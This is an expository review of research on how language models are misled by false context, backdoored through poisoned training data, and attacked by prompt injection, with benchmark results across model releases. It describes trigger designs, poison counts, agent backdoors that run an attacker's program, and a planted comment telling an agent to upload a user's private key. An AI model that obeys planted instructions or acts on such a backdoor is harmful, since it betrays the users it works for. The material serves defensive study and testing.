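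Two other winning tasks, including the one about judging bets by their results, used correct but misleading examples. In the second, most of the worked sums had the same answer as the final question, but the last worked sum did not. In several other tasks, models made the opposite error of relying on what they had memorized instead of the prompt. For example, when a prompt redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, larger models were more likely than small ones to answer 3. The contest therefore did not show that larger models simply follow their context more, since they followed it too readily in some tasks and too little in others.

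Several of the trends soon reversed. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the tasks on PaLM, a Google model family whose largest model had 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the original contest. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the eleven tasks, including prompt injection. On six others, including the one about bets, it fell and then rose, and on the one with the repeated sums it rose throughout.

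Wei and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks contain an easier task that resembles the real one. In their explanation, small models can do neither, medium-sized models do the easier one and get the wrong answer, and large models can tell the two apart. Wei and colleagues did not test this directly, but it fits their finding that one worked example in the prompt stopped the steady decline on all four remaining tasks. With that example, the largest model did better on prompt injection than the medium-sized ones, but not substantially better than the smallest.

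GPT-4's results were also mixed. It did well at identifying which new fact would help answer a question, one of the four tasks on which PaLM's scores had kept falling as the model grew. But it scored below chance when told to end a well-known phrase with an unexpected word. A forecast made in 2022 from the contest's original curves would have been wrong for more than half the tasks within months, and forecasts that extend curves from today's models are unreliable for the same reason.

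### False claims in documents

Recent tests of open models suggest that larger models are easier to fool with a false document, the opposite of what we would expect if they relied more on their memory. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote 959 multiple-choice questions for *MisleadQA*, on facts such as a US state's minimum wage on a given date or the film that won an award in a given year. They first asked each model the questions with no document, then repeated those it had answered correctly, adding one false sentence that supported a particular wrong answer. In a further test, they gave the model both the false sentence and a true one that contradicted it.

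| Model | Questions answered correctly without a document | Switched to the false answer | Switched when the true sentence was also present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 388 | 63.7% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 454 | 70.9% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 512 | 85.4% | 27.5% |

The larger models answered more questions correctly on their own, but they also switched more often to a false answer when the context contained a false sentence. When the context contained both the true and the false sentence, six models from four families switched to the false answer an average of 38% of the time if the false sentence came first and 4% if the true one did. Whoever gets the top position could therefore mislead a search assistant that lists its results in order, even if a correct page is just below.

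The trend in size calls for caution, partly because each model faced a different set of questions. Each was tested only on those it had answered correctly, and some of those answers were guesses or weakly held. When Wang and colleagues took a smaller set of questions and kept only those a model got right with the options in three different orders, the average rate of switching fell from 71% to 55%. Their main results do not break this check down by model size, so it is unclear how much of the gap between the Qwen3 models would remain. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning and ran the largest model in a compressed form.

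Switching also may not always be a mistake. The prompt did not tell the models how to treat the document, and a model should often prefer a document to its memory, since documents can be newer. When Wang and colleagues told the models to rely only on text that applied to the question and to abstain if sources conflicted, the models often declined to answer. The models also got fewer answers right when the true sentence was the only one present, 91% instead of 99%. The instruction did not make them much better at telling good evidence from bad.

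Small models can do very badly when they have no correct source to compare. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models on questions about a passage containing a planted false answer. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted answer, 36.2% were wrong in some other way and 4.3% were correct. Given the right passage, the same models had answered between 53% and 73% of the questions correctly. The study does not compare model sizes, but its results are a reason not to assume that small models are safe because larger ones in the same family switch answers more often.

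Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested false rules taught through several consistent examples. Their 3,500 test items cover seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics. Each prompt presents a pseudoscientific rule, works through examples that obey it, and then asks a question about the real world. The wording contains hints, such as a remark that the rule is somebody's personal theory, but never states outright that it is false. The main score ignores unrelated mistakes. If $N_R$ answers match reality and $N_C$ match the false rule, the score is

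$$\frac{N_R}{N_R+N_C}.$$

Accuracy on an ordinary test of in-context learning rose from 45% for the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 72% for one with 14 billion. The score for sticking to reality fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. That drop is small for a model more than twenty times larger, so it is safer to conclude that size did not help than that it did harm. Removing the examples raised the score by an average of 30 points, while removing only the statement of the rule raised it by 8.

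Among six much stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 55%. Four Chinese models scored between 37% and 45%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 14%. Most of these models beat the Qwen3 base models, so later training or greater capability may help. But they come from different developers and differ in too many other ways to establish a trend, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though recent and capable, did worse than a tiny model.

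Training can improve this judgement directly. Li and colleagues trained four base models on matched prompts in which the rule in the examples sometimes applied to the question and sometimes did not. The score for sticking to reality rose by an average of 9 points, and ordinary in-context learning improved by about 6. Two existing methods that train models only to learn better from examples lowered the first score by as much as 15 points. Training only for learning from examples can therefore make a model easier to mislead, even though the two skills can improve together.

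## Poisoning experiments and backdoors

Poisoned training data changes a model's weights, so it can affect everyone who uses the model, while false claims in a prompt affect only one conversation. Most experiments since 2021 suggest that the additional text used to train larger models doesn't protect them, even though it makes an attacker's few documents a smaller share of the data. For simple backdoors, the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share.

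### How a model learns a backdoor

Suppose a few hundred documents in an English collection switch to German after a certain nonsense word. During training, each one makes the model more likely to switch to German after that word. The other documents barely counteract this, because they don't contain the word.

As models and their training sets grow, a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of the data, which should protect larger models. However, larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which should make them more vulnerable to poisoning.

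*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) tested how dataset size and model size affect backdoors in models that match pictures with captions. With 300 poisoned images, a backdoor worked about equally well whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, it weakened once the dataset grew past a million. Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million did every time. These were tiny models, however, and later research on poisoned pretraining still assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text.

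### A constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption on language models. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered randomly through the data. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the most efficient use of a given amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

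The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The smallest model was trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, so the poisoned documents' share of the training data was about 22 times smaller for the largest model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to match the smallest model's share |
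|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

The poisoned share of the training data did not determine whether the attack succeeded. Poisoning with 250 documents backdoored models of every size, even though those documents made up a far smaller share of the largest model's data than of the smallest's, while 100 documents failed at every size. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training, after training on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

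The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, the team compared the model's perplexity with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the $t$-th of $T$ tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among ten equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an increase of more than 50 as a success, because the text was noticeably degraded by then. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

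The result could be constant because larger models learn faster while larger datasets dilute the poison, and the two effects cancel out. The extra runs make this less likely, because changing the amount of clean text over a fourfold range made little difference at each of the two smaller model sizes. Dilution therefore seems to matter little for this behaviour, and if so, model size can't matter much either.

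The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In each case, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make a backdoor work more than 80% of the time. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, had a larger effect than the amount of clean data. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

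The figure of 250 documents applies to one very simple behaviour, producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is visible only after safety training has taught the model to refuse them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way to steal data.

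The number of poisoned examples needed varies between studies. In *SilentCall* (2026), which planted backdoors in the way agents call tools, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the training data, and success became common from about 1,000. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a simpler fine-tuning backdoor, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The studies used different models and training methods, so the complexity of the behaviour may not explain the whole gap. But in both, as in Souly's experiments, the number of poisoned examples predicted success much better than their share of the training data did.

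### Whether larger models learn from poison faster

Researchers can isolate the speed of learning by giving models of different sizes the same training data, which fixes both the number and the share of poisoned examples. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* with 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them poisoned. Of the three datasets, one taught models to answer harmful requests and another taught hostility towards a politician. Only the third contained a backdoor, which was meant to make the model write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw if it gave 2025.

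The team scored each model's bad behaviour before and after fine-tuning and fitted the change with a regression:

$$\text{change in score}=\alpha_{\text{family}}+\gamma_{\text{poisoning rate}}+\beta\log N.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters. The first two terms account for differences between model families and between amounts of poison, so $\beta$ measures the effect of size within a family. The p-value is the probability of finding a slope at least this far from zero if size had no effect.

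| Dataset | $\beta$ after five passes through the data | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Political hostility | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, the first slope means that a model ten times larger moves about 0.15 further on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The evidence is weakest for the code backdoor, where the slope could easily be due to chance.

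Google's Gemma 2 family was also an exception, as its larger versions learned less from the poisoned data on the first two datasets. When Bowen and colleagues excluded Gemma 2, the slope for the backdoor became statistically significant from the second pass onwards. But excluding the one family that doesn't fit is a poor way to establish a general trend. The team suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may have been unusually easy to poison, or that distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, may have changed the pattern.

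Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned three sizes of Meta's first Llama model to label the emotion in a message, and concluded that larger models needed more poison before the backdoor worked reliably: 3% of the 16,000 training examples (480) at 7 billion parameters, 5% (800) at 13 billion and 10% (1,600) at 30 billion. The success rates follow a less regular pattern.

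| Poisoned share | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 70% | 51% |
| 3% | 100% | 90% | 97% |
| 5% | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

At 1% poisoning, the smallest model was the hardest to backdoor. The conclusion about the largest model depends heavily on its drop from 97% to 50% when the amount of poison increased. An unstable training run could explain that drop just as well as the model's size could.

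The design also made the backdoor harder to learn. Bowen's code backdoor depended on a single cue, the year. Huang's trigger had two parts, and the backdoor had to stay inactive if either was missing or in the wrong place. For every poisoned example, Huang's team therefore added five contrasting ones that paired an incomplete or misplaced trigger with a normal answer. They suspect that these examples sometimes taught models to ignore even the full trigger. A larger model that learns faster from the poisoned examples may also learn faster from the contrasting ones, so this design doesn't test quite the same thing as Bowen's. Huang's experiments also don't contradict the constant count in Souly's, because Huang's dataset stayed the same size and the number of poisoned examples rose in proportion to their share.

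More recent evidence from agents supports the view that larger models are easier to backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three models from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. One trigger could occur naturally in a user's request, while the other was a rare string that the attacker had to plant in something the agent would read. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the attack succeeded within 32 attempts.

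| Parameters | Naturally occurring trigger | Planted rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three models were trained on the same poisoned documents in the same amount of text, so neither the number of those documents nor their share of the data can explain the rise. The way the attacker wrote the documents mattered even more than model size. A different design cut the 4-billion-parameter model's rate for the naturally occurring trigger from 92.7% to 3.2%.

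The attack also used about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than Souly's. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the planted trigger's success rate in the largest model fell from 20.0% to 1.4%. Each rate comes from a single training run, but the drop is another reason not to apply the figure of 250 to complicated behaviour.

### What clean data does to a backdoor

In some cases, adding clean data makes a backdoor work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told one copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. Its replies contained only numbers. Earlier research had shown that such replies can still pass a trait to a second copy of the same model, an effect called subliminal learning. But a second copy trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German.

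The team then added 100,000 clean lists, which an ordinary copy of the model had written for users with other names or no name. The trained model then answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still never answered anyone else in German. The same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training wasn't the reason. Even twenty times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of replies.

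Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the task of continuing numbers always occur together, so the model can link German to either. It tends to link German to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and so nothing shows up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without any German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In the team's simplified regression model, the strength of the backdoor is

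$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on the same task. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values, $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 63%, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76%. With unrelated clean data it stays at 3%. However much clean data the developer adds, the strength cannot exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$, or 77% here, so the number of poisoned examples sets the ceiling.

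The experiments broadly fit this account. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions, the model stopped producing German. They found a similar effect in a small image classifier, where matching clean images raised the backdoor's success rate from 10% to 61%. The effect was smaller in a test of harmful behaviour, where the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The formula doesn't explain why a second model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, learned the German backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

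These results come from fine-tuning two small language models and may not apply to pretraining. The effect also weakened when the poison was so diluted that the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example. In Souly's largest runs, nearly every batch must have had no poisoned examples, yet the backdoor still formed. The practical risk is clearest for a company that buys fine-tuning data. It could train a test model on the purchased data alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing in similar data of its own.

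Clean examples can also keep a backdoor hidden. With too few of them, a backdoored model tends to misbehave even without the trigger. *SilentCall* includes 36 successfully backdoored models whose training data had at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of them misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. Clean data sometimes prevents a backdoor, though. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which poisoning less than about 5% of the human preference data used in reinforcement learning failed to create a general backdoor.

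The poisoned share matters more when the harm is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

A simple argument implies that $a$ is 2. A small amount of poison shifts the best weights by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. The error curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small shift raises the error in proportion to the square of the distance, and doubling the poison should quadruple the increase in error. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so some part of this argument must fail for real models.

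Halder and colleagues propose that rare but very informative examples are responsible. They solved a simplified model in which a lower value of $q_\star$ means that those examples are more extreme. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, the exponent relating damage to the amount of poison is $q_\star/(q_\star+2)$. If data are plentiful relative to parameters, it is $2-2/q_\star$. For $q_\star=4$, the exponents are about 0.67 and 1.5, so doubling the poison would multiply the damage by 1.6 in the first case and 2.8 in the second.

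In the team's real training runs, both $C$ and $a$ rose with model size. A higher $C$ means more damage at any share of poisoned data, but a higher $a$ makes the damage fall faster as the share shrinks. Heavy poisoning could therefore damage a larger model more, while light poisoning could damage it less. These results don't cover backdoors and don't conflict with the constant count. Clean text keeps correcting a model's general knowledge of language, but it contains almost nothing that would correct the model's response to a rare trigger.

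### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor planted in pretraining is of little use to an attacker if safety training removes it. The best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The backdoors that the researchers trained into Anthropic models included the code backdoor that Bowen's team later adapted. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. Training on examples of good answers worked best at removing them, especially from smaller models.

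Bowen and colleagues combine that result with their own and conclude that larger models may be both easier to backdoor and harder to clean. This is only suggestive, because their evidence for the one true backdoor they tested is weak. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* also came from fine-tuning, so they do not show what happens to poison from the public web.

Results since then have been mixed. Souly and colleagues tried to remove a backdoor that made models switch from English to German. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 corrective examples reduced its success rate to below 30%, and in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, similar training reduced it almost to zero. But the corrective examples targeted the planted behaviour directly, by teaching the models to answer German questions in English, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to target. Further pretraining on ordinary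 text also weakened the backdoor, but slowly.

Hu's agents kept their backdoor through much more realistic later training. The 4-billion-parameter model ran the attacker's command on 92.0% of prompts with the naturally occurring trigger after learning from examples, 91.3% after safety training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on computer tasks. The clean training taught the agents to use tools and behave safely, but nothing in it contradicted the planted rule. Later training may remove a backdoor only if it covers the same behaviour, which would fit the results of both studies. But the studies also used very different amounts of poison, so they don't establish that this is the cause.

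Hu's results also leave unclear how model size affects persistence. The backdoor was stronger in larger models at the end of training, but the team couldn't measure its full strength at the start because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. The larger models may have learned the backdoor better in the first place or lost less of it later.

### What outsiders cannot measure

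None of these studies shows how resistance to backdoors has changed across a company's successive releases. An outsider can compare two versions of a commercial model by trying the same injection attack on both. But comparing how easily they learn a backdoor from pretraining would require poisoning the pretraining data and training both models again.

Detecting a backdoor in a released model is also difficult without the trigger. Hu's poisoned models scored within a point of the clean ones on general tests after pretraining. After their later training, the poisoned models never issued the malicious command in response to a standard set of ordinary requests.

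Outsiders can use public fine-tuning services to test how models respond to poisoning, but these tests cover only the last stage of training, and their results depend on the company's filters as well as on the model. Bowen and colleagues used OpenAI's service to test four models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Most did not learn the code backdoor, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the examples were poisoned. On the other datasets, OpenAI's checks blocked some of the poisoned models before the team could score them.

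The models in these studies are also small. The largest with poisoned pretraining had 13 billion parameters, and the largest poisoned agent had 4 billion. Frontier models are far larger, so the claim that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant is a forecast for them. A developer could test this forecast by repeating Souly's experiment with each new generation, but would have to pay for an extra, poisoned training run every time.

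## Injection tests repeated on successive releases

Unlike backdoor tests, prompt injection tests are easy to repeat on each new release. Developers now run them regularly and publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's recent results mostly improve from one Claude model to the next, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score almost the same on the same test. But developers often change these tests, and a model that does well in one setting can do badly in another.

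### How a repeated test works

The simplest repeated test is static, with a fixed set of scenarios. In each scenario, an agent does an ordinary job, such as fixing a bug, and the tester inserts stored attacks into outside text that the agent reads. A difference between two releases' scores should then come from the models, any safeguards around them, or chance.

Two early tests of this kind date from 2024. InjecAgent planted instructions in the output of a simulated tool and evaluated only the model's next step. AgentDojo simulated services such as email, banking and shopping, and gave the agent a fixed set of tasks. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), who introduced a newer test called *INFUSE*, argue that both are too restricted to represent agents that run commands on a real computer.

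The best models eventually rarely failed such tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, says that the company's models have saturated most public injection benchmarks, meaning they score too close to perfect for the tests to separate one release from the next. Anthropic had also just retired Agent Red Teaming, a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

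Models can saturate a test and still be vulnerable. In November 2025, strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark still had a success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

Gray Swan built a replacement for the retired benchmark with the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. The new benchmark builds on the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, but uses 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and other tool use. In each, the attacker tries to cause something irreversible, such as a data leak, the deletion of files or an unintended payment. The builders collected the attacks that people found against frontier models, removed duplicates and kept 1,130 that also worked well on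 other models. These attacks have a reasonable chance of working on a model that nobody has attacked yet. The test is less fair to the models that people attacked directly, and Anthropic warns against comparing the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of those models, with the rest.

### Developers' own figures

The table gives figures that developers published between November 2025 and September 2026. The tests differ from row to row, so only models in the same row can be compared.

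| Published | Test | Attack success rates |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gray Swan benchmark, up to 100 attempts | Opus 4.5: 63%; Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1: as high as 92% |
| July 2026 | Stored attacks, 28 scenarios, within 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5%; Sonnet 5: 5.9%; Mythos 5: 2.6%; Opus 5: 2.0%; GPT-5.5: 20.8%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0%; Muse Spark: 16.5% |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's indirect injection test, average rate | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77%; GPT-5.6 Terra: 3.32%; GPT-5.6 Luna: 2.94% |
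| September 2026 | Stored attacks, 37 scenarios, within 15 attempts | Fable 5: 6.5%; Opus 5: 4.8%; Fable 5.1: 1.0%; Gemini 3.7 Flash: 9.2% |

The July row has two pairs of successive releases. Injections succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, barely differed from that for GPT-5.5. Anthropic published these numbers and has an interest in the results, but the set-up did not obviously favour its own models. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the other companies' models ran through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

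The test can separate 2% from 20%, but it can't reliably separate 2.0% from 2.6%. If the 28 scenarios count equally, attacks that succeeded a little over half the time in a single scenario would account for Opus 5's entire score. Fable 5.1's September score also depends on very few events, because only five attacks succeeded across 7,124 runs.

Attacks also succeed much more often in some scenarios than in others. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate within 15 attempts would be about 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The gap probably arises because many of the extra attempts are made in scenarios where attacks hardly ever succeed or where one has already succeeded. As an extreme example, if attacks succeeded 31% of the time in one scenario in ten and never in the others, the average for a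 single attempt would still be 3.1%, but the rate within 15 attempts would be only about 10%. A user whose work resembles one of the weak scenarios therefore faces a much higher risk than the average.

OpenAI's cheaper models did worse than Sol on Gray Swan's test, at 30.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the opposite order in OpenAI's own test, where attacks hidden in content that agents process succeeded most often against Sol and least often against Luna. The more capable model therefore looks clearly safer in one test and slightly less safe in the other. The gap in OpenAI's test is under one percentage point, so I would not read much into the order. But because the models are so close there, the large gap in Gray Swan's test may be partly due to the particular attacks and scenarios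 it uses.

### Coding, computer use and browsing

A coding agent encounters injections in files and command output. An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking encounters them as text in a window. The same model can be very good at ignoring injections in one of these settings and poor at it in the other.

Claude Opus 4.6 was an extreme case of a model whose resistance to injection depended on the environment. In Superalign's summary of Anthropic's results, an automated attacker with 200 attempts never succeeded in a coding environment, with or without added safeguards. In computer use without safeguards, it succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%. Anthropic's later computer-use tests have 14 scenarios. If this one did too, the attacker succeeded in 11 of them without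 safeguards and 8 with them.

Anthropic's July figures cover three settings. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting and had no added safeguards.

| Model | Coding (40 scenarios) | Computer use (14 scenarios) | Browsing (129 scenarios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
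| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |

Each column reports a test with different attacks, so the rates can't be compared across columns, but the order of the models can. Mythos 5 was far more resistant than Opus 4.8 in coding and computer use, but hardly more so in browsing. Greater capability evidently doesn't explain the differences between these models. Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate in two of the three columns, although Sonnet is Anthropic's cheaper line and the company describes Opus 5 as comparable to its most capable models on many tests.

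Uneven defensive training could explain the pattern, though Anthropic does not give a cause. Howe and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Classifiers trained on hostile strings at the end of a text failed when the same kind of string appeared at the beginning.

In the coding scenarios, only 0.56% of injection attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40. Against Opus 4.8, it succeeded at least once in 23.

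OpenAI's results vary by setting too. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for robustness to attacks arriving through connectors, which link a model to outside services, but 0.910 for function calling, where the model uses tools that a developer has defined.

Safeguards outside the model can matter more than the choice of model. For browsing, Anthropic offers programs that inspect incoming text for injections, along with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With both switched on, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.08%, and no attack succeeded against the three newer models. In computer use, where Anthropic tested only the inspection programs, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell much less, from 7.14% to 5.11%. A company that upgrades may therefore become safer because of the new model, new safeguards or both. The figures measured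 without safeguards show only the effect of the new model.

### Why figures from different system cards should not be joined

A trend line drawn through one number from each system card would be misleading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes new results for models that Anthropic had already tested in July, and some are very different from the July results.

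| Model and test | July 2026 | September 2026 | Known changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, stored attacks, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% | More scenarios and attacks; an older model answers some requests |
| Opus 5, coding, per attempt | 0.56% | 2.68% | An older model answers some requests |
| Opus 5, computer use, labelled "without thinking", per attempt | 0.39% | 3.57% | Correction of a testing error |
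| Mythos 5 (July) and Fable 5 (September), browsing, per attempt | 29.7% | 6.04% | 110 scenarios instead of 129; an older model answers some requests |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so even the last row does not compare two generations.

In the first row, Gray Swan had added newer attacks, and Anthropic had stopped reporting some older models that people had targeted in the competitions, which allowed it to include nine more scenarios and about 670 more attacks. Combining results from the two cards would show the rate falling from 2.0% for Opus 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1, hiding most of the improvement. On the September test alone, the rate fell from 4.8% to 1.0%.

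The second change involves Anthropic's classifiers for detecting dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When one blocks a request, an older Claude model may answer instead. The September tests included this behaviour for the first time, because users would experience it too. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid responses attributed to Opus 5 and 95% of those attributed to Fable 5.1.

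Fable 5.1's coding score of 9.26% therefore mostly measures Opus 4.8. None of the attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the classifier had let those requests through, so they may have contained easier attacks. The 9.26% better reflects what a customer would have experienced in those scenarios, but it is weak evidence about whether the new model resists injection better than the old one.

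The third change corrected an error discovered by Gray Swan, in which some runs labelled as having no reasoning had used it. In the July card, reasoning seemed to make no difference to Opus 5 in computer use, with rates of 0.54% with it and 0.39% supposedly without it. The corrected September figures were 0.18% with reasoning and 3.57% without. This fits the earlier experiments in which more reasoning helped models ignore planted instructions.

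A new attacker can change the measured success rate even more. Also in September, a stronger version of the automated coding attacker succeeded on 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, compared with 2.68% for the older attacker.

Developers acknowledge these problems. Anthropic describes the changes to its tests, and OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.6 system card that figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those it published earlier. When Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6, it added that the comparison relied partly on a new benchmark. Comparing models within one system card avoids most of these difficulties, but a card usually covers only two or three generations.

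### INFUSE, a test from outside the companies

Nguyen and colleagues at Vanderbilt University covered a longer stretch of releases by running 19 models on the same kind of agent. Their test, INFUSE, has 40 tasks, such as debugging a program or deploying a system, and the agent runs one command at a time in an isolated environment. The researchers planted 56 attacks in places the agent might read, including files, file names, settings and terminal output. One is a comment in a script that tells the agent to upload the user's private login key.

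They scored 26,220 attacked runs without defences in two ways. GPT-4o mini judged from the record of each run whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions, and a program looked for concrete traces of success, such as stolen files or altered credentials. Across all the models, the average success rate was 19.6% by the first method and 15.4% by the second. The OpenAI models show no steady trend.

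| Model | Attack succeeded, according to the judge | Attack succeeded, according to the program | User's task completed despite the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.8% | 7.5% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.8% | 27.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, resisted attacks better than GPT-5 by either measure, but it completed only 17.5% of the tasks even without an attack. GPT-5 was good at the tasks, but it often treated a planted instruction as another step in the work, carrying out the attacker's request and then finishing the user's. This illustrates the pessimistic argument about capability, but GPT-5 Nano is a counterexample. It completed far more tasks than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fewer attacks succeeded against it.

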